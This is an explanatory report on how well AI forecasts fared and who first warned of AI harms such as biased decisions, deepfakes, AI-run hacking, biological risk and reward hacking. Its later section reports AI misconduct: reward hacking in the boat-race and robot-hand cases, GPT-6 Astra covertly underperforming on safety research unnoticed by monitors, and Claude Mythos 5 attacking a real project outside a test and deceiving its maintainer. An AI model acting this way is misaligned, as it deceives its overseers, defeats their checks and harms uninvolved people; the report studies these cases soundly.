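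Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with about 740 researchers, most of them new, and their forecasts were very inaccurate. Nine milestones came sooner than the median researcher expected, and none came late. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being reached so soon. Some had already been reached before the survey. A program called Pluribus had beaten champion poker players in 2019, but the researchers expected AI to reach that standard in 2027.

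Perhaps the researchers assumed that nobody would ask about something AI could already do. That can't explain their forecasts for five more milestones, which they put between four and ten years away. ChatGPT, which came out three months after the survey closed, reached all five.

Alexander suspects that the same profession forecast so well in 2016 and so badly in 2022 because many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable instead of predicting a date. Between the two surveys, the expected dates for the same milestones moved later by a median of three years. In 2016 "five to ten years" happened to be a good answer for moderately hard tasks, but by 2022 many of those tasks were months away.

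Other answers from 2016 also suggest that the researchers had no settled view. Their median estimate was 45 years until machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 122 years when the question was about every occupation.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in late 2023, after ChatGPT became famous, and 2,778 researchers replied. Their median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, down from 2060 a year earlier. They also gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI would build a payment website from scratch, produce a convincing new song in a popular musician's style and fine-tune a language model by itself. AI systems can now do all three, so these forecasts have not failed as the 2022 ones did.

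The largest errors in the surveys concern mathematics. The 2016 group did not expect AI to match the best students in the Putnam, an American university competition, until 2051. In late 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's paper, well above the best human score. The 2016 group also expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top journal in 2066, and the 2022 group said 2037. Few people would now defend either date, since a mathematician working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, in November 2026. That proof might not count under a strict reading of the survey's milestone, because a mathematician was involved and the AI was also required to come up with the theorem.

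The researchers made the opposite mistake about robots and games. They expected that by about 2021 machines would fold laundry as well as people do and beat the best StarCraft and Angry Birds players. None of this had happened when Levermore and Alexander graded the forecasts.

### The 2022 tournament

Grace surveyed people who build AI, most of whom had no record as forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, a US organisation whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, put the same questions to experts and to people with such a record. In 2022 its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in AI or in nuclear, biological or climate risks. They first made forecasts alone, then debated in teams and tried to persuade each other.

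Many of the 172 questions concerned catastrophes later this century, but by mid-2025 the answers to 38 were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports the results, including four on AI. Three of these were about scores on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. The figures below are the probabilities each group had given to the actual outcomes.

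| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more on every question. The four results are far from independent, because they all depended on how quickly language models improved. If they count as a single surprise, they favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by a factor of between 2 and 4, which is a modest reason to prefer the experts. If they were independent, the factor would be about 65.

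Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. One reason may be that the experts also expected faster progress in climate technology, wrongly. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines captured about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. So the experts may have done better on AI partly because they were optimistic about technology in general, and AI happened to progress quickly.

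Superforecasters and experts easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed no change and another that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks these methods did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or about unlikely events that did not occur. The methods' success is therefore not good evidence that extending trends would have predicted the AI results. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the median did not clearly beat the extended trend.

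### A panel's forecast about mathematics

In June 2025 the institute began a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, employees of AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven hard problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. In *Wave 2* (2025), which covers answers from that August and September, the median expert gave AI a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The superforecasters' median for 2030 was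 almost identical.

Less than a year later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 of its AI agents had solved a Millennium Prize Problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the agents found a "singularity", a case in which the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids break down. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, developed with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The next day, volunteers who maintain Lean, a proof-checking language, verified the proof.

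Under the question's rules, it is not clear that the panel's 10% forecast has already failed. The answer is "Yes" only if there are "credible reports" from the Clay institute that AI, or people with substantial help from AI, found a solution. If people found it with AI's help, three of five specialists must also agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it.

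MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* sets out the institute's position as of late November 2026. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, the institute called the Navier–Stokes problem "apparently" settled, but it now lists both that problem and the Riemann hypothesis as "active" rather than "solved". It will consider a solution for the prize only once mathematicians generally accept it and at least two years after it is published in a suitable outlet. Even a solution published on the day of OpenAI's announcement could not be considered before September 2028.

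Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and one of Murphy's co-authors, had noticed this rule. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that he took "solved" to mean that the Clay institute had applied its own conditions, so he gave only a 2% chance for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The prize is not part of the question's wording, so a looser reading is possible.

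The forecasts for 2027 score very differently under the two readings.

| Forecast for 2027 | Brier score if the answer is "No" | Brier score if the answer is "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert, 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Mayland, 2% | 0.0004 | 0.96 |

If the Clay institute follows its prize timetable, everyone who gave a low figure for 2027 will get an excellent score, including people who thought AI was decades away from such a proof. The panellists' written reasons are more informative. Some gave low figures because of the two-year rule, and they may well be right. Others argued that the problems needed "deep conceptual breakthroughs" that language models could not make, and they were wrong. The institute's president was also wrong to say in June 2025 that AI was very far from being able to "say anything serious" about any of the problems.

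Users of Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts, did somewhat better. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) was a simpler question, and 230 forecasters had together put the chance at 38%. A stricter version, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (Metaculus, 2024), also requires publication in a journal. Its median forecast was December 2035, but only 17 people had answered.

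The panel has underestimated AI on other questions too. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33% by the time the results came out, about five years ahead of the median forecast. The set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five.

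By the spring of 2026 the panellists had become more optimistic, but AI was still progressing faster than they expected. METR, a US organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The estimate was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May.

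The same survey asked when most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercial system that beats nine in ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Experts and superforecasters both gave it an 80% chance before 2100. If it comes by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Since 2025, the superforecasters' average rating on a ten-level scale of how much AI will matter by 2040 has risen by 0.39, and the experts' by 0.20.

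The institute first reported that the average expert on the panel saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses the best human minds by the end of 2030. But the survey had asked what percentage of panellists would choose that description in 2030. An expert who saw a 23% chance that AI would obviously surpass people would not need to expect exactly 23% of the panel to say it had. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after readers pointed out the difference.

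### Forecasters who expected rapid progress

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, invited its readers to forecast the year ahead, and 421 did. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed their median forecasts.

| Measure | At the start | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
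|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
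| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five test forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. This record is much better than the tournament's or the panel's, but the task was easier because the forecasts were for only one year ahead and each question included a recent score from which to extend the trend. Epoch AI thinks the crowd did badly on Cybench partly because many respondents did not extend the trend. They also assumed that companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores.

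People in the crowd who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to predict higher scores, but they were about as accurate overall as people who expected it later. The accuracy of their forecasts for 2025 is therefore little help in deciding who is right about 2030.

Forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory were worse. Even these enthusiasts expected only about half the revenue that the three companies achieved. The $4.7 billion starting point was out of date, but their forecasts would still have been too low with the true figure of about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, which would have given $19 billion at most, but it grew almost fivefold. They also expected the public to worry about technology much more than it did, and OpenAI raised its rating of its models' biological risks sooner than they expected.

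Epoch AI wrote its review with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group with a well-known record. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the project after leaving OpenAI, published a story in 2021 about how AI might develop up to 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander calls the story a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. By then Alexander was working with Kokotajlo on the sequel, so he was not a neutral judge.

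The sequel, *AI 2027*, appeared in April 2025. In it, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a company that automates first its programming and then its research during 2027, and ends up with superintelligence. The five of them thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their median dates were later. Many readers missed the difference, and the project added a note to explain it.

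Ten months later, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and estimated that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario had the best model scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. The company was valued at $500 billion four months later than predicted.

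The 65% figure depends on the method of averaging. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which the group considers less important than what models can do, so it averaged by category. Weighting every prediction equally would have raised the figure to 75%, and the project deserves credit for publishing the lower one. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a more generous outside review from autumn 2025, found that reality was only about a month behind the scenario.

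The group overestimated progress in 2025 and moved its dates back. By the end of that year, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" was late 2029. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In spring 2026 he brought the date forward to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and admitted that their earlier method had "huge weaknesses". It relied on METR's task lengths, and nobody knew what length would amount to an automated coder.

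The biggest change came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. At that point, a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its automated ones. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

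They changed their minds mainly because of METR's eleven-week investigation of Anthropic, which drew on internal data and staff interviews. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the details. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the extra speed. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI would be speeding up progress to about 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*.

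METR based its estimate on Anthropic's own combined index of test scores, and other assumptions about how hard the tests are gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR called the 80% a very uncertain guess. It also concluded that extra computing power could not explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report leaves out the evidence. If METR is right, the group was too optimistic about 2025 and then, after correcting itself, too pessimistic about 2026. It is too early to grade the group's forecast for 2027.

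Other people who publish dated predictions about AI have mixed results. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee, argued in a 2024 essay that AGI by 2027 was plausible. Two years later, a contributor to an online forum checked eight of the essay's main predictions in a scorecard named after it, *Situational Awareness* (2026). Three were on track, four were still open or too recent to judge, and one, that freely available models would fade away, was clearly wrong.

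The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own one-year predictions since 2018. It counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong, a success rate of 48%.

### What company leaders predicted

The people who run AI companies have usually predicted earlier dates for AGI than anyone else. By early 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all said AGI would arrive within about five years. The table shows grades for some of the best-known predictions by industry leaders.

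| Who | Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Wrong; Tesla launched a small service in 2025 |
| Elon Musk of xAI, 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human, "probably next year" | 2025 | Too early |
| Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, January 2025 | His company and its partners solve a Millennium Prize Problem within "a year or year and a half" | July 2026 | OpenAI solved one in September 2026 |
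| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | September 2025 | Too early for the industry; Amodei said it was true within Anthropic |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, June 2025 | AI systems that can work out new insights | 2026 | Right |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, 2025 | A billion-dollar company run by two or three people with AI, in under two and a half years | 2028 | Open |

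These leaders' predictions were too early more often than too late, but we can't tell from the list how often they are right, because it contains predictions that drew attention and executives talk about the future constantly. Altman's successful prediction was also rather loose. The Navier–Stokes proof certainly counts as the new insight he predicted, but a generous judge might have accepted something much smaller.

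Hassabis's remark about the Millennium problems was one of the best clues available. The date he gave was only about two months too early, although he was wrong about the company. Many panellists ignored the remark or dismissed it as publicity, because optimism helps chief executives attract investors and staff. Mayland, who had to decide "whether the CEO of Google DeepMind is a serious person or not", gave it more weight than anything else, and his 40% forecast for 2030 was twice the panel's median.

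Hassabis was describing work his own company was already doing on a single problem, with a deadline about eighteen months away. Predictions like that draw on knowledge that outside experts lack. A chief executive who gives a date for AGI is making a much broader guess, and may know little more about it than a well-informed outsider.

### Who erred in which direction?

Researchers, superforecasters and the expert panel have all underestimated progress in software, especially in mathematics and programming. Overestimates more often depended on machines working in the physical world or on how people would react, as with laundry robots, robotaxis, carbon capture and public concern about technology. One likely reason is that a computer can check a proof or run a program in seconds, so developers can train a model on huge numbers of attempts. Robots learn more slowly because they have to handle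 real objects.

There are exceptions on both sides. Angry Birds is software, and the short-timeline forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench. They also underestimated revenue, which depends on what customers will pay for.

It is harder to say who was best, because the groups mostly answered different questions. Only experts and superforecasters have repeatedly answered the same ones. The experts did better on AI in the 2022 tournament, but on the later panel the two groups have given similar forecasts and made similar mistakes. The AI Digest's readers came closest to the actual test scores, but they were forecasting one year ahead in a field they followed closely, while the tournament's participants were forecasting about three years ahead, before ChatGPT was released.

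Some of the tournament's remaining questions could separate the groups more sharply. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, the experts will score 0.83 and the superforecasters 0.98, both very poor. If he doesn't, both groups will score below 0.01, and the question will barely distinguish between them.

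## Who warned early of the AI harms that have since appeared?

Forecasters can be right about test scores and dates without foreseeing any of the harm AI does. Researchers usually gave the first specific warning of seven harms and dangers that were prominent by late 2026, often because they had seen a small system go wrong. Intelligence agencies and forecasting groups did not give the first warning of any of the seven. One group of experts described AI-assisted hacking and faked videos of politicians years in advance. Another group, looking fifteen years ahead, thought general-purpose AI was too remote to examine.

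Three joint reports matter most in the comparison. Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) convenes a panel every five years and published its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, in 2016. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, built on the conclusions of a workshop at Oxford. The latest, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is the second edition of an assessment that governments requested at a summit in 2023.

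The table lists the earliest widely known, specific warning from each kind of source. Nobody has searched all the literature, so earlier ones may exist. Like other histories that start from known harms, the table leaves out false alarms.

| Concern | Researchers | Expert groups | Journalists | US intelligence agencies | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions | 1996: a general account of how software discriminates | 2014: a White House review fears for "longstanding civil rights protections" | 2016: ProPublica on risk scores for defendants | Outside their remit | Well documented |
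| Synthetic media in politics | 2017: a Harvard study on cheap forgery of audio and video | 2018: Brundage and colleagues on leaders' "inflammatory comments they never actually made" | 2017: *The Economist* on faked footage | 2019: deepfakes | Common; effect on votes unproven |
| AI-assisted hacking | 2016: a demonstration of automated, personalised phishing | 2018: Brundage and colleagues on "automation of vulnerability discovery" | 2017: Gizmodo reports, without proof, that it has begun | 2016: in general terms | Real attacks; skill rising fast |
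| Help with biological weapons | 2020: AI could reduce the skill an attacker needs | 2024: interim edition of the international report | 2023: *Science* on a test of chatbots | AI missing from the biological threats in the 2026 assessment | Models beat virologists on a written test; no known attack |
| Models that deceive or please their graders | 1960: Norbert Wiener on machines given the wrong purpose | 2024: interim edition of the international report | No early example known | 2026: humans must "maintain control of the machines" | Documented in tests |
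| Harm to young users of chatbots | 1976: Joseph Weizenbaum on "delusional thinking in quite normal people" | 2020: UNICEF's draft guidance on AI for children | 2018: the BBC on chatbots that missed signs of child abuse | Outside their remit | Lawsuits over deaths; scale unknown |
| Loss of entry-level jobs | 2015: Richard and Daniel Susskind ask how juniors will learn | 2016: AI100 on jobs in general | 2025: *The Atlantic* on recent graduates | 2016: jobs in general | Disputed |

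Researchers, like the press, have an unfair advantage when judged as a group because there are so many of them, so it is fairer to count how many of the seven harms a single document covered. One of the best, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, listed 21 risks a year before ChatGPT came out. They included discrimination, disinformation, help with cyberattacks, misplaced trust in humanlike chatbots and damage to jobs. These match five of the seven harms in some form, though the paper did not single out children or junior workers.

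Surveys came later. In 2023, more than a year after a faked video of Ukraine's president appeared, AI Impacts asked AI researchers about eleven worrying scenarios, and 86% expressed substantial or extreme concern about false information such as deepfakes.

### Bias in decisions and in language

Computer programs were already producing discriminatory decisions when the first warnings appeared. In the 1980s St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a program to choose which applicants to interview. Its designer had made it match past selectors' choices, so it marked down women and people with non-European names. Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found the school guilty of discrimination in 1988. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum gave a general account of the problem in *Bias in Computer Systems* in 1996.

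The best-known warning about modern AI is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested how well three companies' software could tell men from women in 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The worst system misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while no system misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

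*Gender Shades* measured an existing fault, with a clear implication for anyone planning to rely on face recognition. In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a shoplifter. Matching faces is a different task from classifying gender, so *Gender Shades* did not predict this error directly. But in 2019 the US standards agency had found that many matching programs also produced far more false matches for Black and Asian faces.

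The companies responded to *Gender Shades* by improving their products. In a follow-up test, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from about 21% to under 2%. The warning therefore prevented some of the harm it described. Most claims that a warning prevented harm lack such before-and-after measurements.

Whether a system is biased can depend on how bias is defined. In 2016 ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation, examined COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. It found that, among people who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants and about 24% of white defendants as higher risk. The company that sold COMPAS replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups.

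Both were right. If p is the share of a group who reoffend, then:

false alarm rate = hit rate × (1 − precision)/precision × p/(1 − p)

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score cannot have the same hit rate, precision and false alarm rate for both. Suppose that in each group, the score flags 60% of the people who reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. If half of the first group reoffend, the score wrongly flags 40% of those who don't. If 40% of the second group reoffend, it wrongly flags 27% of those who don't. ProPublica correctly warned that innocent Black defendants would face more false alarms, but no adjustment to the program could have removed that gap without creating another.

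In 2021 Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues published a broader warning, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They argued that ever larger language models would absorb prejudice from the internet, use a great deal of energy and produce text so fluent that readers would assume someone meant it. They also expected extremists to use such text for recruitment. Gebru had lost her job at Google a few months earlier in a dispute over the paper. Google said she had resigned, and Gebru said the company had fired her.

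The warning about fluency has held up especially well. In 2023 two New York lawyers submitted a legal brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. But Bender and colleagues also doubted that building larger models was a good direction for research, and they described a language model as stitching together word sequences "without any reference to meaning". People still argue about whether models understand anything, but the paper was a poor guide to what models would be able to do. Their successors now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

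### What the AI100 panel expected in 2016

The first AI100 panel had 17 members, including leading AI researchers and scholars of law and economics. Stone, Brooks and colleagues found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". They added that nobody had built machines with self-sustaining long-term goals, or was likely to in the near future.

Read literally, that finding has not been proved wrong. "Imminent" does not usually mean "within ten years", and in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still judged that AI systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control. But the panel was asked to look ahead to 2030, so a reader could easily have taken the finding as reassurance about the whole period.

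The larger mistake was about the kind of AI people would build. The panel expected specialised systems, each of which would need "years of focused research and a careful, unique construction". Grosz and Stone, who had led the project's standing committee and its first panel, wrote in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that general-purpose AI "remains science fiction". Two months after their article appeared in print that December, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a single language model that could attempt translation, summaries and question answering without special training for any of them.

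The panel missed some harms because it studied only eight areas of life in North American cities, such as transport and healthcare, and left out military uses. Its members also gave little weight to views they thought too optimistic or too pessimistic, because they wanted a "balanced and sober assessment". This is a reasonable way to avoid hype, but it can also filter out early warnings.

The panel did warn about two of the seven concerns. It wrote that predictive policing could lead to "innocent people being unjustifiably targeted", although it thought good software might also reduce human bias. Its chair, Peter Stone, spoke of "profound challenges, affecting jobs and incomes" in Stanford University's *Stanford-hosted study examines how AI might affect urban life in 2030*. None of the main messages Grosz and Stone list is about faked video, biological weapons or models that mislead their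 graders.

The project's latest panel reached very different conclusions. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports the panel's findings that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging" and that few people predicted even five years ago where AI would be now. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the panel's warning that its own report "will be out of date by the time you read it". A five-year cycle is too slow for AI, since the 2021 panel finished its work a year before ChatGPT was released.

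### Faked videos and automated hacking

Brundage and colleagues asked how people might deliberately misuse AI within about five years. The 26 authors came from universities, research institutes, security firms and OpenAI. They described nineteen kinds of misuse: eight in computer security, five involving physical attacks and six in politics. They cautioned that these were examples and that some might not be possible by 2023.

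Several of the political examples in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) came true within the period it covered. The paper warned of "highly realistic videos" of leaders saying things they had never said, and a fake video of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appeared in March 2022. It was crude and few people believed it. The paper also warned of the use of cloned voices for fraud, and in 2019 criminals imitated an executive's voice to steal about €220,000 from a British energy company, as *The Wall Street Journal* reported.

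The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence, published in 2018, made forecasts about hacking that were right but early. At the time, its authors knew of no documented attack that used AI, only demonstrations by security researchers. In one demonstration in 2016, an AI system wrote personalised Twitter messages that persuaded many people to click on a link. The first strong public evidence of AI doing most of the work in a serious attack came in November 2025. Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its model, Claude, against about thirty organisations, and estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. Two of the paper's 26 authors, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, had by then co-founded Anthropic.

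AI's hacking skill has risen sharply since. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. No model had beaten the institute's smaller, weakly defended network until April. The newer test had no active defenders, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start. The result therefore does not show that they could break into a well-guarded company.

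The effect on victims is less certain. Clubic reports in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that researchers had logged more than 100,000 software flaws by mid-November. VulnCheck, a security firm, attributes most of the rise to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of flaws, the same share as before, but because the total has doubled, the number exploited has also doubled, from roughly 700 to 1,400.

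Brundage and colleagues did not decide whether AI would help attackers or defenders more, and neither did Bengio and colleagues eight years later.

The examples of physical attacks have matched events least closely. In one, an assassin hides a bomb in a cleaning robot that recognises a minister's face, but no such attack is publicly known. Armies and terrorists have used cheap drones on a huge scale, but people steer most of them.

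*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) set aside bias, mass unemployment and accidents, so it could have foreseen only three or four of the seven concerns. It gave about four years' warning of a faked video of a leader and more than seven years' warning of AI-run hacking, the two concerns it examined most closely. Greg Allen and Taniel Chan of Harvard had already covered much of the same ground in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), a study for IARPA, the US intelligence research agency. American intelligence officials had paid for a warning about forged video before their own public assessments mentioned deepfakes.

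### Machines that satisfy the grader

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician who studied automatic control, gave the oldest warning in the table. In 1960 he wrote in *Science* that "we had better be quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one we really want. He was thinking partly of game-playing programs, which were already learning to beat the people who wrote them.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, turned this worry into research problems. One was "reward hacking", in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. They imagined a cleaning robot that gets a reward for seeing no mess, and so switches off its camera. The paper came out three months before AI100's report, which suggests that the idea was available to the panel.

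Experiments soon produced real examples. In December 2016 Clark and Amodei described a program that OpenAI had trained to play a boat-racing game. The game awarded points for hitting targets, so the boat circled, hitting the same ones, and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players. The following year, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand by asking people which video clips looked better. The hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

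This problem may grow as AI systems become more capable. Developers can train only on a score, which is the true quality of the work plus the grader's error. In a simple model, quality and error vary independently along bell curves, with variances Q and E. When a score is above average, real quality accounts on average for Q/(Q + E) of the excess. If Q and E are equal, half of the excess is error. A system that finds new ways to fool its grader increases E, so a smaller share of each improvement in its score is real.

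Evidence from large models was plentiful by 2026. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues studied versions of an OpenAI model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted.

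OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without admitting it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when told the work was safety research and about 16% when told it was research to improve AI's abilities. An earlier model had shown almost no gap. OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly failed to detect the underperformance, which OpenAI linked to the model's ethical doubts about the tasks. OpenAI thought an open refusal would often have been reasonable.

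In a more alarming incident in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was taking a UK AI Security Institute test of hacking ability when it attacked a real software project outside the test and tried to deceive the project's maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) says that no harm resulted. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking and left the model connected to the internet. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, uninvolved person, it attacked just as often.

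It is debatable how much of this the early papers predicted. They predicted that training would reward the appearance of success, which Højmark and colleagues measured. Astra's underperformance fits that prediction less well, because it lowered the model's scores and seems to have been motivated by scruples. The philosopher Nick Bostrom came closer in *Superintelligence* (2014), which described an AI that hides its intentions from the people testing it. But Bostrom expected such an AI to behave well until it was strong enough to take over, and none of the 2026 cases shows such a plan.

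### A biological risk that experts judged too late and too early

Warnings about AI and biological weapons began before chatbots were good at biology. In 2020 John O'Brien and Cassidy Nelson of Oxford wrote that AI could reduce the expertise an attacker would need. In 2023 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with no scientific training spent an hour questioning chatbots, which named germs that could cause a pandemic and explained how to obtain the materials. Critics pointed out that a search engine could supply much of the same information.

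The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the first large attempt to quantify these risks. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

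Most participants expected AI to reach that standard after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, a few months after they answered, so their forecasts were off by at least five years. The institute dates the ability to after the survey, although some accounts imply that models already had it when the experts answered.

The test is hard. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access correctly answered 22.1% of the questions in their own specialities, while o3 answered 43.8% and did better than 94% of the virologists. The questions are about what to do when an experiment goes wrong, which textbooks seldom explain.

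The same institute then found an error in the opposite direction. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI's usefulness in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use the best AI models of mid-2025, some without their usual safeguards. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the results with 77 people's earlier forecasts.

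| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Novices who completed all three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

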